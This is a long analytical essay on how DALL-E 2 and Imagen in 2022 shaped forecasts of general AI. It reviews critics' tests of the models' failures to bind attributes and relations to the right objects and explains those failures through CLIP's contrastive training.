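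LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued for years about when general AI will arrive, is a more promising place to look for changed forecasts. One member spent days, probably dozens of hours in all, testing DALL-E 2 for Swimmer963 (2022), *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*. Given a list of only eight objects (a box, a chair, a computer, a ceiling fan, a lamp, a rug, a window and a desk), DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven of them, in sensible positions, in a room whose walls and floor the prompt had not mentioned. Swimmer963 found this in some sense more impressive than a perfect art style would have been. However, when a prompt described two characters, DALL-E 2 mixed up their traits. Swimmer963 concluded that using it still felt like communicating with an alien entity that theoretically understood English. Swimmer963 assessed DALL-E 2's abilities one by one but gave neither an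 earlier nor a revised forecast of when general AI would arrive.

### People who connected the pictures with general AI

The most direct statements that DALL-E 2 was a step toward general AI came from OpenAI, which built it. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts that 45 minutes after announcing the system, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that AGI was going to be "wild". Around the same time, Prafulla Dhariwal, who worked on DALL-E 2, told Technology Review that OpenAI's aim was to create general intelligence. He called models that connect vision and language "a crucial step" toward teaching machines to perceive the world as humans do, and eventually toward AGI. In its headline, the magazine called DALL-E 2's picture of a horse-riding astronaut "a milestone in AI's journey to make sense of the world".

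Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the fullest reasoning in a first-day interview reported in *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022). He said general AI would need "multimodal" understanding, meaning that it could associate a word with an image or a set of images and vice versa. He considered DALL-E 2 an important step toward OpenAI's goal because it was an attempt to create an AI with that understanding.

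Both halves of that argument are open to question. People blind from birth reason perfectly well, so general intelligence may not require pictures, though a system that could not handle images would certainly fail at many jobs. And an attempt at multimodal understanding may not have achieved it, since Kahn's article itself mentions the mixed-up cubes. Even if Sutskever was right on both counts, a forecaster would still have to estimate how many steps are left after this important one and how long each will take.

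The pictures hadn't changed his mind either. He had already made similar comments about the first DALL-E, which Freethink's *New AI can draw pictures, inching closer to humanlike smarts* quotes him calling a step toward a "grander goal". Someone who already expects a result should change his forecast only a little when it arrives. The OpenAI statements are therefore good evidence of what the company's researchers believed, but weak evidence that DALL-E 2 gave them reason to believe it more strongly. OpenAI also had money to raise and a product to launch, which is a reason to give its researchers' enthusiasm less weight than a surprised outsider's.

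Altman's blog post was more cautious than his tweet. He wrote that DALL-E 2 seemed to "understand" concepts and how they relate to each other, putting the verb in quotation marks. He imagined an "AI office worker" that would take requests in ordinary language, but gave no year. He also saw the failure of the conventional wisdom as a reminder that AI is very difficult to predict, which is a reason to be less confident in any date, early or late.

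Automating jobs in the reverse of the expected order doesn't by itself bring general AI closer. If painting had seemed one of the last and hardest obstacles, AI's early success at it could mean that the remaining obstacles are easier than they look, or only that painting was a narrower skill than people thought.

In a comment on Swimmer963's post, the writer Gwern argued that developers could fix DALL-E 2's failures with existing techniques, so the failures did not point to any deep limit. He thought DALL-E 2 had trouble with complex scenes because it relied on CLIP, whose text encoder was very small, and he expected that connecting an existing language model to the image generator would solve much of the problem. Google then announced Imagen, which took roughly that approach, and Gwern claimed it as strong support for his argument.

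Gwern's prediction is better evidence than most of the reactions that spring, because he made it before the result was in, though Marcus immediately disputed whether Imagen had overcome the failures. But the prediction was about image models. It supports the view that making the parts bigger would make the pictures more accurate. Someone who thinks general AI mainly requires bigger models might reasonably take some encouragement from that, but Gwern's comment includes no estimate of how much.

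### Why did Cotra change her forecast?

In an influential 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as a yardstick. At the time she gave such an AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, which she raised to 35% in August 2022. Her median, the year by which she thought its arrival was as likely as not, moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 3 August 2022).

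The change from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, from about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to about 0.54 (0.35/0.65). Cotra did the same calculation and concluded that everything she had observed and worked out over the two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a change in what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote human worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could speed up the development of everything else. This requirement is less demanding, so she expected AI to meet it sooner, and her reasoning did not depend on the appearance of any new system.

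Several of her other reasons also corrected the original model. She now thought that the first transformative systems might not need to learn long, complicated skills efficiently, which would make them cheaper to train. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that enlarging language models to about the scale of the brain would be enough. She allowed for profitable AI products bringing more money into research, and for AI speeding up that research. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

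Only two of Cotra's reasons were mainly about what AI systems had recently done. The first was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale and had not "hit a wall", but she had expected this, so it raised her confidence only modestly. The second was that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. As a reader of her post pointed out, the surprise came mostly from two benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems and a broad test of academic knowledge. Both are tests for language models. DALL-E 2 and Imagen might count as continued progress with scale, but Cotra did not mention them there.

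She was also surprised, in the other direction, that companies had not found more uses for language models beyond novelty. She had been looking for uses such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping.

The images may still have influenced Cotra, or plenty of other people, without appearing on a list of reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, then decides that DALL-E 2 was 1.2 times as likely if it does arrive by then as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 0.18 to 0.21, which raises the probability to about 17.5%. Cotra wrote that her 2020 probabilities had bounced around quite a lot, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. A change of two or three points would be too small to distinguish from that variation. She also worried about social pressure on her forecast, since most of her friends expected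 AI to arrive soon, while a large revision might make her earlier views look unreasonable.

### What reached the newspapers

Three weeks after Cotra's announcement, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2022) brought her new forecast to a much larger audience in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*. He begins with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had invited him to test. He had spent hours asking it for things like a suburban home shaped like a croissant, and he liked its picture of "infinite joy" so much that he planned to frame it. He then says that AI has also made major progress outside art, and most of his examples come from other areas: AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, GPT-3's prose, Copilot's code and the conversations of Google's LaMDA.

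Roose says Cotra moved from 15% to 35% because systems like GPT-3 were improving rapidly. He leaves out her main reason, the lower bar, which makes the change sound more like a reaction to new products than it was. Even so, the systems he credits are language models. A reader could easily connect the croissant house he starts with to the 35%, but neither Roose nor Cotra did.

Roose also wrote that fewer experts were confidently predicting that we had years or decades to prepare for world-changing AI, but he gives both an old and a new number only for Cotra. Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, had also shifted to earlier dates that spring. But DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that handled many different kinds of task, in the same months, so we can't tell from the timing alone what caused the shift.

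### People who urged everyone to calm down

Marcus thought it was tempting but mistaken to conclude from a picture of an astronaut on a horse that general AI must be imminent. In June, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* gave a similar warning about DALL-E 2, GPT-3 and Gato. Marcus based his argument on what the systems got wrong.

Karpf's reply to Roose, published the same day, left the technical questions to others. He complained that technology journalists had seemed convinced ever since DALL-E 2 came out that "The Future" was about to arrive, and said he had seen the same thing happen before in the archives of WIRED magazine. He recalled that early in the pandemic, many AI experts had confidently predicted that neural networks would play a major role in diagnosing and treating COVID, and they had been disastrously wrong. He also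 claimed that after two years of hype, GPT-3's only use was as material for think-pieces. This was unfair even then, since Roose mentions people using it for marketing emails and video games, and Karpf himself expected it to produce passable marketing copy very soon.

Karpf's stronger argument was that institutions would slow adoption. Even if GPT-3 could write advertising copy as well as the average professional for a fraction of the cost, a marketing executive would still have to tell the boss that average copy was all the company needed, and he doubted that many would volunteer. Housing, health care and education would be slower still, because he thought their high prices came largely from regulation and the way those sectors are organised, which cheaper labour would not fix. He expected many industries to have absorbed narrow AI in 20 to 30 years, with existing laws and customs shaping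 how they used it.

This objection applies to good image and language models alike, and it counts more against early dates for transformative AI than against early dates for general AI. A machine could do most intellectual tasks for years before hospitals and schools reorganised around it. The objection is also weaker against Cotra's 2022 forecast than against her earlier one. If the decisive step is automating AI research, the first customers are the companies that build the AI, and they would probably adopt it readily.

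## What did the critics' tests of DALL-E 2 and Imagen find?

In 2022 critics found that DALL-E 2 usually drew the things a prompt named but often got the relations between them wrong. How often it failed depended on how strict the test was. Its success rate could be moderate if one good picture in ten was enough, but zero if every picture had to be right. Nearly all the tests used DALL-E 2 because Google did not let outsiders try Imagen.

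### Fourteen difficult prompts

Gary Marcus and two computer scientists tested DALL-E 2 on 14 prompts in April 2022, soon after one of them got access. They generated ten images for each prompt and judged the images themselves (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*). At least one image was fully correct for 5 of the 14 prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct images.

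The critics wrote the prompts to probe suspected weaknesses, and meant them to be much harder than the ones people were showing off online. So the result of 5 out of 14 doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would have got a good picture. The individual results are more informative because they show what kinds of mistakes occurred.

The most successful prompt was for a couple in evening dress, caught in heavy rain on the way home without umbrellas. All ten pictures showed a man and a woman in formal clothes, and six were clearly right. Of the other four, two had an umbrella, one seemed to be set indoors, and in one the rain might already have stopped. OpenAI did not allow users to publish photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so the team asked again for an oil painting. This time five were right and five had umbrellas. In a third run, with nearly the same wording, two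 were right and eight had umbrellas.

Chance alone could produce six, five and two correct pictures in runs this small, so any result from a single set of ten calls for caution. The team also did not try the prompt without the words "no umbrellas", so we can't tell whether those words had any effect. A system that was unaffected by them and drew umbrellas in half of all rainy scenes would have scored about the same.

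Another prompt was about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war. DALL-E 2 refused it, probably because of the word "war", so the team instead described the two animals holding opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its end in its mouth, while a cat jumps over the rope. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a many-legged creature, but none had more than one of the relations right.

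DALL-E 2 failed in a different way on the prompt "An old man is talking to his parents". The sentence is short and has no colours or positions to mix up, but drawing it correctly requires working out that the parents must be even older than the man. None of the ten pictures showed this. DALL-E 2 did better on another test of common sense, correctly leaving the leaves off a maple tree in a New England January. The same prompt asked for a man standing in the tree's shadow, but he was not in the shadow in any of the pictures.

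Marcus and colleagues did not list the five successful prompts, but four are clear from their comments: the couple in the rain, a pair of patterned basketballs, a pear cut into seven pieces and an elephant behind a tree. The last three got one correct picture each, though counting the pear was generous because its seven pieces could not all have come from one pear. The fifth prompt was probably a tomato on a pumpkin or some turkeys behind a screen door, and they expressed doubts about both. Counting the oil-painting run, that makes nine or ten correct pictures out of 140, or roughly 7%. About half of them were of the couple.

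The three critics called DALL-E 2's visual quality stunning. They found that it followed instructions about style and viewpoint, and almost always drew every object when a caption had only two or three. Properties given in a caption generally appeared in the picture, but not necessarily on the right object. Swimmer963 had found much the same, and notes in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that the system kept two characters distinct only when they differed in a single trait, such as hair colour. This is weak evidence that it could bind traits to the right character, because a picture of one person with red hair and one with blue is correct whichever of them has the red hair.

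Marcus and colleagues also pointed out that how to score the system depends on its use. An artist choosing from ten images needs only one good one, but people who rely on an AI system where mistakes could be dangerous need it to be right nearly every time. They questioned whether DALL-E 2 was progress toward the reliability, comprehension and common sense that a general AI would need, and the stricter standard is the relevant one for at least reliability.

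### A horse riding an astronaut

When Google announced Imagen in May, Saharia and colleagues claimed it had "a deep level of language understanding". Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but Marcus published four of its attempts at the DrawBench prompt "A horse riding an astronaut", and all four were wrong. He compared the prompt to the newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it is rare.

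A system that got the prompt right half the time would still get all four pictures wrong about 6% of the time, so the result makes it likely that Imagen usually failed, but not that it always did.

Marcus raised the failure on Twitter, and several people offered explanations. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, jokingly suggested that Imagen had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, suggested that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the request. Gašper Beguš, a professor at Berkeley, wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things are common in the world. Someone else suspected that the captions in the training data were the cause.

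Then Behnam Neyshabur (2022), a scientist at Google, showed on Twitter that Imagen could draw the scene after a small change of wording. It produced a correct picture for "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and another for "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut". With "shoulders", almost all of the images were right. Neyshabur thought this was because the word gives more of a hint, whereas people often use "on back of" for riding a horse in the ordinary way. He admitted that having to reword the prompt was not ideal, but thought people should acknowledge the progress. (A similar wording worked less well with Parti.)

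Imagen could draw a horse on top of an astronaut, so Marcus argued that its failure with the plain prompt could "only have one explanation": it did not understand the prompt. He thought this also cast doubt on its success with the astronaut riding the horse, which might have come from something more like keyword matching than from combining the meanings of words.

The rewording shows that Imagen could draw the scene. It also makes it unlikely that Imagen had rejected the idea as silly, since adding the word "shoulders" doesn't make the idea less silly. Beguš's suggestion is still possible, because a strong tendency to draw riders and horses in their usual arrangement could override a short prompt but not a more explicit one.

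Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that before taking word order into account, a system treats an astronaut on a horse as 100 times as likely as a horse on an astronaut. If the word order of the plain prompt favours the unusual scene by a factor of 10, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of the usual scene, and only about 9% of the pictures come out right. If the words "on shoulders of" favour the unusual scene by another factor of 100, the odds become 10 to 1 the other way, and about 91% come out right. The system reads word order equally well in both cases, but the second prompt contains more clues. This would also explain why "shoulders" worked better than "back".

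Even if this explanation is right, it does not support Google's claim of deep understanding. In English, word order determines who is riding whom. People rely on it almost entirely, even when the result is absurd, which is why they get the joke about the man who bites a dog. A system whose expectations override the grammar does not interpret the sentence as a person does. The explanation does affect how much improvement to expect. If Imagen gave word order some weight but too little, a better text encoder might correct that, whereas if it ignored word order entirely, there would be less reason to expect improvement from making the same parts bigger.

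Marcus was right that the astronaut on the horse proves little. A system that ignored word order would also put the astronaut on top, since that is the usual arrangement. A better test would have been to run the prompt and its reverse many times and compare how often the horse was on top. If the rates were equal, word order had no effect. Marcus could not run this test because he had no access to Imagen, and he openly acknowledged that he had to rely on a few published examples. He granted that his analysis might be wrong, but doubted it.

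One of Marcus's reasons was a test by the DeWeese lab at Berkeley, which asked a member of the Imagen team for a picture of a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen drew the red cone and the green cube, left out the grey cube, and replaced the blue cylinder with a blue cube. This is only one reported result, but in one respect it is better evidence than the horse, because common sense gives no reason to leave out a grey cube. His remaining reason, that the architecture has no step for working out a sentence's grammar, is a claim about causes, not a test.

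Marcus distinguished between whether Imagen understands language and whether a skilled user can get the right picture out of it. In an email that Marcus quotes, Ernest Davis similarly wrote that getting what you want after playing with the prompt is useful when a person is working with the system, but isn't enough for AI that has to be reliable.

### Fifteen relations and 169 raters

Critics in spring 2022 had judged a few pictures by eye. Two Harvard psychologists, Conwell and Ullman (2022), tested DALL-E 2 more systematically in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They used short prompts, chose the objects at random and had other people judge the images.

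The psychologists started with 15 relations that researchers had studied or proposed as basic to human thinking. Eight were physical, such as *in*, *on*, *under* and *tied to*. Seven were agentic, meaning that someone does something to someone or something else, such as *pushing*, *kicking*, *helping* and *hindering*. For each relation, they drew five random pairs from a list of six objects (a box, a cylinder, a blanket, a bowl, a teacup and a knife) and six agents (a man, a woman, a child, a robot, a monkey and an iguana). They restricted some pairings so that, for example, the covering object was always a blanket. This gave 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife".

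The researchers kept the first 18 images that DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt, or 1,350 in all. They then recruited 180 people online and dropped 11 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 169 saw ten prompts, each with its 18 images in a grid, and selected every image that matched the prompt. On average, 23 people judged each image.

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Average agreement that the images matched | 95% interval |
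|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 22.2% | 18.3–26.6% |
| Physical relations | 40 | 16.9% | 11.9–23.0% |
| Agentic relations | 35 | 28.4% | 22.8–34.2% |
| "a child touching a bowl" | 1 | 87% | 80.1–93% |
| "a monkey touching an iguana" | 1 | 11% | 5.3–19.7% |

Agreement was clearly above 25% for only three relations, *touching*, *helping* and *kicking*, and above 50% for none. Strictly, 22.2% is the average share of raters who accepted an image. It could mean that every rater accepted about a fifth of the images, that about a fifth of the raters accepted each image, or anything in between. Conwell and Ullman suspected that some of the advantage for agentic relations came from generous raters. A picture of one robot touching another might pass as one robot helping another if the viewer imagines a reason. Raters have less room to be generous about whether a teacup is under a cylinder.

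*Touching* had the highest average, 42%, but results varied widely between pairings common in photographs, such as a child touching a bowl, and rare ones, such as a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman concluded that the good pictures probably came from familiar combinations in the training data, not from a general grasp of what touching is. Outside the main test, they noted that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. In their view, someone who has learned the relation "on" can apply it to any two objects.

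Random pairs test for this well, but they also create scenes that are awkward to draw. A box on a knife is physically odd, and a monkey with an iguana requires two convincing animals in close contact. The test does not show whether a rater who left a picture unselected was rejecting the relation or could not find an object, such as the iguana.

The spatial benchmark Visor scores whether both objects are present and, when they are, whether the relation between them is right. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) reports that DALL-E 2 drew both objects in the right relation 37.89% of the time on Visor, against 18.81% for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2's score is more than twice the 16.9% that Conwell and Ullman found for physical relations. The two tests used different prompts and different ways of judging, so the gap is better evidence that failure rates depend on the test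 than that DALL-E 2 changed.

None of these tests included human drawings for comparison. If Conwell and Ullman had given the same prompts to 18 illustrators and mixed their work into the grids, we would know how high a good score could be. The 87% for the child and the bowl shows that raters accepted most pictures of a clear scene, so the low scores for the physical relations are probably real failures. But even a skilled illustrator might score well below 100% on *hindering*, because it is hard to show in a still picture what the other person was trying to do. Marcus and colleagues' finding that no prompt produced ten correct images has the same problem, since ten human artists might not all have made it clear that the turkeys were behind a screen door and not a window.

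Marcus reports that Conwell and Ullman later worked with Rupert Tawiah-Quashie on a larger study of DALL-E 3 and again found systematic trouble with relations.

### One in ten, or all ten?

Marcus and colleagues counted prompts with at least one correct image, while Conwell and Ullman averaged over all the images. These scores can look completely different for the same system. If each image is right with probability p, independently of the others, then for n images

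P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

P(all right) = p^n.

If each image has a 22% chance of being correct, a set of ten has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78^10) of including at least one correct image and about a one in 3.8 million chance (0.22^10) of being entirely correct. From the same images, an enthusiast who requires only one correct image per prompt could therefore say that the system succeeds on nine prompts out of ten, while a critic who requires all ten to be correct could say that it never succeeds.

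The same arithmetic applies to developers' showcases. For its first DALL-E post, OpenAI generated 512 pictures for each caption. A system that was right only 1% of the time would produce about five correct pictures in a set that size, and a good ranking program could put them at the top.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, and Conwell and Ullman's results show that this is wrong. If DALL-E 2 instead had an 88% chance of success on a quarter of prompts and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 22%. But at least one of ten images would be right for only 25% of prompts, rather than 92%, because extra attempts don't help when the chance is zero. All ten would be right for about 7% of prompts, rather than one in several million, because some prompts are easy.

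These numbers are an extreme case, but for any given average success rate, more variation between prompts means that fewer prompts get at least one correct picture and more get only correct pictures. The two *touching* prompts show how much success rates can differ between real prompts. If we treat the raters' agreement as the chance of success, ten pictures of the child and the bowl would all be correct about 25% of the time. Ten pictures of the monkey and the iguana would almost never all be correct, and would all be wrong about 31% of the time.

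The April results also don't fit well with a single success rate for all prompts. If every picture had a 7% chance of being correct, about seven of the 14 prompts should have produced at least one correct picture. Marcus and colleagues found five, a difference small enough to be luck. The result for the couple in the rain is harder to explain as luck, because at 7% per picture, a prompt would get five or more correct pictures out of ten only about once in 3,000 tries.

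For some prompts, more attempts hardly seem to help. Swimmer963 spent half an hour trying to get DALL-E 2 to draw two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. It could combine New York with a pirate ship, or put the dogs in uniform with spyglasses, but it never drew the whole scene. An average success rate is little use to a user with that request, and a best-of-ten score would count the prompt as a single failure, the same as one that succeeded on the eleventh try.

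Visor addresses part of this problem by generating four images per prompt and reporting how often at least one, two, three or all four are correct. If each image had an independent 37.89% chance of being correct, which is DALL-E 2's overall rate, about 85% of prompts would produce at least one correct image and 2% would produce four. Readers can compare the actual results with these predictions to see how much success depends on the prompt.

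### Words with two meanings

*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) tested whether DALL-E 2 follows the basic rule that a word normally has one role in a sentence. In "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", the bat may be an animal or a piece of wood, but it can't be both. DALL-E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 such prompts, with 12 images each, both meanings appeared in about 80% of the pictures.

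They also found that DALL-E 2 applied the properties of one object to another. When they asked for a fish and a gold ingot, all 12 pictures showed a golden fish. When they left out the word "gold", none did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the misplaced property appeared in 97.2% of the pictures for the test prompts and 15.2% for the controls. They got a similar result with ten pairs in which an object's name affected something else in the picture (92.5% against 6.6%). One prompt described a tall bird with long legs and a long neck at a construction site, without using the word "crane", and DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and a construction crane.

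The controls make this study more convincing than a collection of funny pictures, though some are better than others. Removing "gold" from the fish prompt isolates the effect of that word. For "a zebra and a street", which often produced a zebra crossing, the control was "a zebra and a gravel street". Gravel streets rarely have crossings, so this control doesn't prove that the word "zebra" caused the crossing. "A horse and a street" would have been a better test.

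Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to bring out the flaw. They note that it is easy to miss in random samples and rarely occurs when the wording is explicit. The prompt "a fruit bat", for example, produced only the animal. In preliminary tests, DALL-E mini, a much smaller model, drew only the more common meaning of each word. Stable Diffusion made the error less often, partly because it often didn't follow the prompt at all. The researchers suspected that the weaker models made fewer of these errors because they were picking up less of the text. If so, some errors can become more frequent as a system improves, so a simple count of errors is a poor measure of progress.

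### Grammar and word order

In October 2022, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus extended the criticism from relations to grammar in general in *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*. They tested eight phenomena: pronouns and what they refer to, passives, word order, coordination (joining phrases with words like "and"), comparatives, negation, structural ambiguity and ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in, as in "the man is eating an apple and the woman a pear"). Linguists also call the rules about pronouns "binding", but this is unrelated to the binding of colours to cubes.

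Leivada and colleagues concluded that DALL-E 2 could not reliably work out meanings that fit a sentence's grammar, although young children routinely master all eight phenomena. But the comparison with children is about understanding sentences, whereas DALL-E 2 also had to draw its answer. A four-year-old who understands "the taller woman is holding the shorter woman's hat" might still produce a drawing that raters would reject.

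*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can match pictures to captions, so the results don't depend on drawing ability. It contains 400 sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model scores how well each caption fits each picture. It passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for both pictures, and the image test if it scores the right picture higher for both captions. To pass the group test, it must pass both of these tests.

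| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |

To pass the text or image test, a model must choose correctly between two options twice, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. To pass the group test, it must score both correct combinations higher than both wrong ones, which happens one time in six with random scores.

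CLIP did worse than chance on two of the three tests. This can happen when a model tends to prefer one picture whichever caption it gets, because it then fails the image test, which random guessing would sometimes pass. Thrush and colleagues tested a dozen kinds of model, and none did better than chance on the image or group test. Marcus and colleagues cited this result against DALL-E 2 because CLIP is one of its parts. The result applies less directly to Imagen, which does not use CLIP.

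Some Winoground examples are hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a later analysis which found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning about the picture and the text, and 12.5% have unusual or barely grammatical captions. Together, these make up at most 128 of the 400 examples. CLIP passed the group test on 32 examples. Even if all 32 were among the remaining 272, CLIP's score on those 272 would be about 12%, still below chance.

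## Why did the models attach colours and relations to the wrong objects?

There is fairly strong evidence that CLIP is partly why DALL-E 2 mixed up the cubes. DALL-E 2 generates images from CLIP embeddings, and CLIP did badly on Winoground's word-order tests. CLIP's training did little to make it record which colour belongs to which object, and OpenAI's own experiments suggest that its embeddings lose this information. But CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because Parti and the first DALL-E also mixed up properties, and neither generates images from CLIP embeddings.

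### What CLIP's training rewarded

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. At each step, the training program takes a batch of N pictures and their N captions. The image encoder turns picture i into a list of numbers, u(i), the text encoder turns caption j into another list, v(j), and the program rescales both to length 1. It then scores all N × N combinations of picture and caption:

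s(i, j) = u(i) · v(j) / τ

The dot product u(i) · v(j) is larger the more closely the two lists agree. The number τ, which the program also adjusts during training, controls how much a small difference in agreement matters. Training reduces a quantity called the contrastive loss:

loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ) + log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(j, i) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP picks the right caption for picture i out of the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right picture for caption i. If both were always 1, the loss would be zero.

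A batch might contain four captions: "a red cube on top of a blue cube", "a dog asleep on a sofa", "two sailing boats at sunset" and "pancakes with butter". Suppose a model ignores word order and gives each correct pairing of image and caption a score of 5 and each wrong one a score of 0. Since exp 5 is about 148, the model gives the correct caption for the cubes a probability of 148/(148 + 3), or 98%, and the loss for that pair is only 0.02. Paying attention to word order would not help here, because no other caption mentions cubes.

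Suppose we add a fifth pair, a picture of a blue cube on top of a red one with the matching caption. The model that ignores word order encodes the two cube captions identically, so each cube picture scores 5 with both. The probability of the right caption drops to 148/(148 + 148 + 3), or just under 50%, and the loss for each of these pairs rises to 0.70. The model can remove this loss only by encoding which cube is on top, both in the caption and in the picture.

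A batch containing both a caption and its reverse would have been very rare. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 captioned pictures. If the collection contained exactly one picture with the reversed caption, it would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of landing in the same random batch as the original on each pass. OpenAI made 32 passes through the collection, so the two captions had about a 1 in 380 chance of ever sharing a batch. Gwern Branwen made the same argument without the arithmetic in his LessWrong comment on DALL-E 2, now on his website as *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. He wrote that only pictures with the same objects in a different relation would force CLIP to learn the relation, and that its training includes few of those.

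Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a network to write out each picture's caption, a method that would have put more pressure on CLIP to learn word order. To write "a red cube on top of a blue cube" with the colours in the right order, a network has to distinguish which cube is on top. But this network learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words were in the caption, in any order (a "bag of words"). Replacing word prediction with matching captions to pictures made training another four times more efficient. OpenAI measured this efficiency on ImageNet, where the task is to name what a photograph shows, so neglecting word order didn't lower a method's score.

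Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP's performance did not depend much on the size of its text encoder. The basic version of that encoder has only 63 million parameters, compared with 4.6 billion for Imagen's. A small text encoder is good enough if it mostly has to detect which words are in the text.

### Did CLIP really ignore word order?

The batch arithmetic shows that CLIP could do well without using word order, but not that it did so. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP and three other models that match pictures with text. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photo collections and had the models find the right photograph for each caption. Most of the models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Cutting the photographs into pieces and rearranging them also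 made little difference. So the usual tests of these models could hardly have revealed a failure to use word order.

In one set of tests, a model had to choose between two captions that used the same words in a different order. For a photograph of a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 such cases, where guessing would give 50%. In another 23,937 cases, the wrong caption reversed a relation between two objects, and CLIP averaged 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

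These scores are above chance, but some of the advantage may come from the captions alone, since cats are more often described as "crouched" than as "open". The other models didn't always use even that clue from the wording. Shown a horse eating grass, BLIP gave an 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse", a caption a person could reject without looking at the picture.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also retrained CLIP on harder batches, adding very similar pictures and wrong captions made by reordering the words of the right ones. The retrained model handled properties and word order significantly better. Since its basic design hadn't changed, this suggests that the lack of such examples was a large part of the problem. However, reordered captions are often ungrammatical ("scene with remarkable a ball blue"), so CLIP may partly have learned to reject bad English instead of checking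 who is doing what in the picture.

### One embedding for two different scenes

CLIP represents each picture as a single embedding. In the version behind DALL-E 2, the embedding has 1,024 numbers, which Ramesh and colleagues could compress to 319 while keeping nearly all of the information. Even 319 numbers are more than enough to record which of two cubes is on top, but whether the encoder records it depends on whether training rewards doing so.

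Imagine an embedding with just four numbers, which measure how much red, how much blue, how many cubes and how much stacking a picture contains. A red cube on a blue cube would get the same four numbers as a blue cube on a red one. Adding a number for "red cube" and another for "blue cube" doesn't help, because both pictures contain one of each. The embedding needs a number for something like "red above blue". Ten colours make 90 such ordered pairs for this one relation, and every further relation needs its own. An encoder is unlikely to learn all of these if they almost never reduce the loss. More complicated scenes also strain the embedding's capacity, and Gwern argued that any embedding of fixed size will struggle as a prompt gets more detailed.

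DALL-E 2 has the same weakness even if its prior works perfectly. If the two stacks have nearly the same embedding, the decoder has little information about which cube to put on top.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the system without a prompt. They encoded pictures in which it was difficult to match attributes to the right objects, then had the decoder reconstruct the pictures from the embeddings. In two of their three examples the colours of two objects got mixed up, and in the third the decoder did not reliably reproduce which object was larger. This is good evidence about the cause because misreading a prompt can't explain errors made without one. But three examples chosen for their difficulty don't give an error rate, and the experiment can't show whether the embedding lacked the information or the decoder failed to use it.

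GLIDE, which uses no CLIP embedding, was better than DALL-E 2 at colouring the right objects. This also suggests that the CLIP embedding contributed to DALL-E 2's errors. Ramesh and colleagues show GLIDE's advantage for only one prompt, but Google's DrawBench ratings confirmed it.

DALL-E 2's decoder gets information about the prompt from GLIDE's text encoder as well as from the CLIP embedding. The text encoder turns the caption into a sequence of embeddings, and the CLIP embedding is attached to that sequence as four extra tokens. But keeping the text encoder did little to help the model attach colours and relations to the right objects.

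The decoder's training may explain why. The CLIP embedding came from the picture that the decoder had to reproduce, so it was usually a much better guide than the caption. The team also left out the caption in half of the training examples but the CLIP embedding in only 10%, so the decoder had to rely on the caption alone in just 5%. When the team later gave it only the caption, the pictures were clearly worse than with either kind of CLIP embedding. The decoder had probably learned to use the caption only as a minor supplement, although nobody tested this explanation by changing the percentages.

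### Testing binding without drawing

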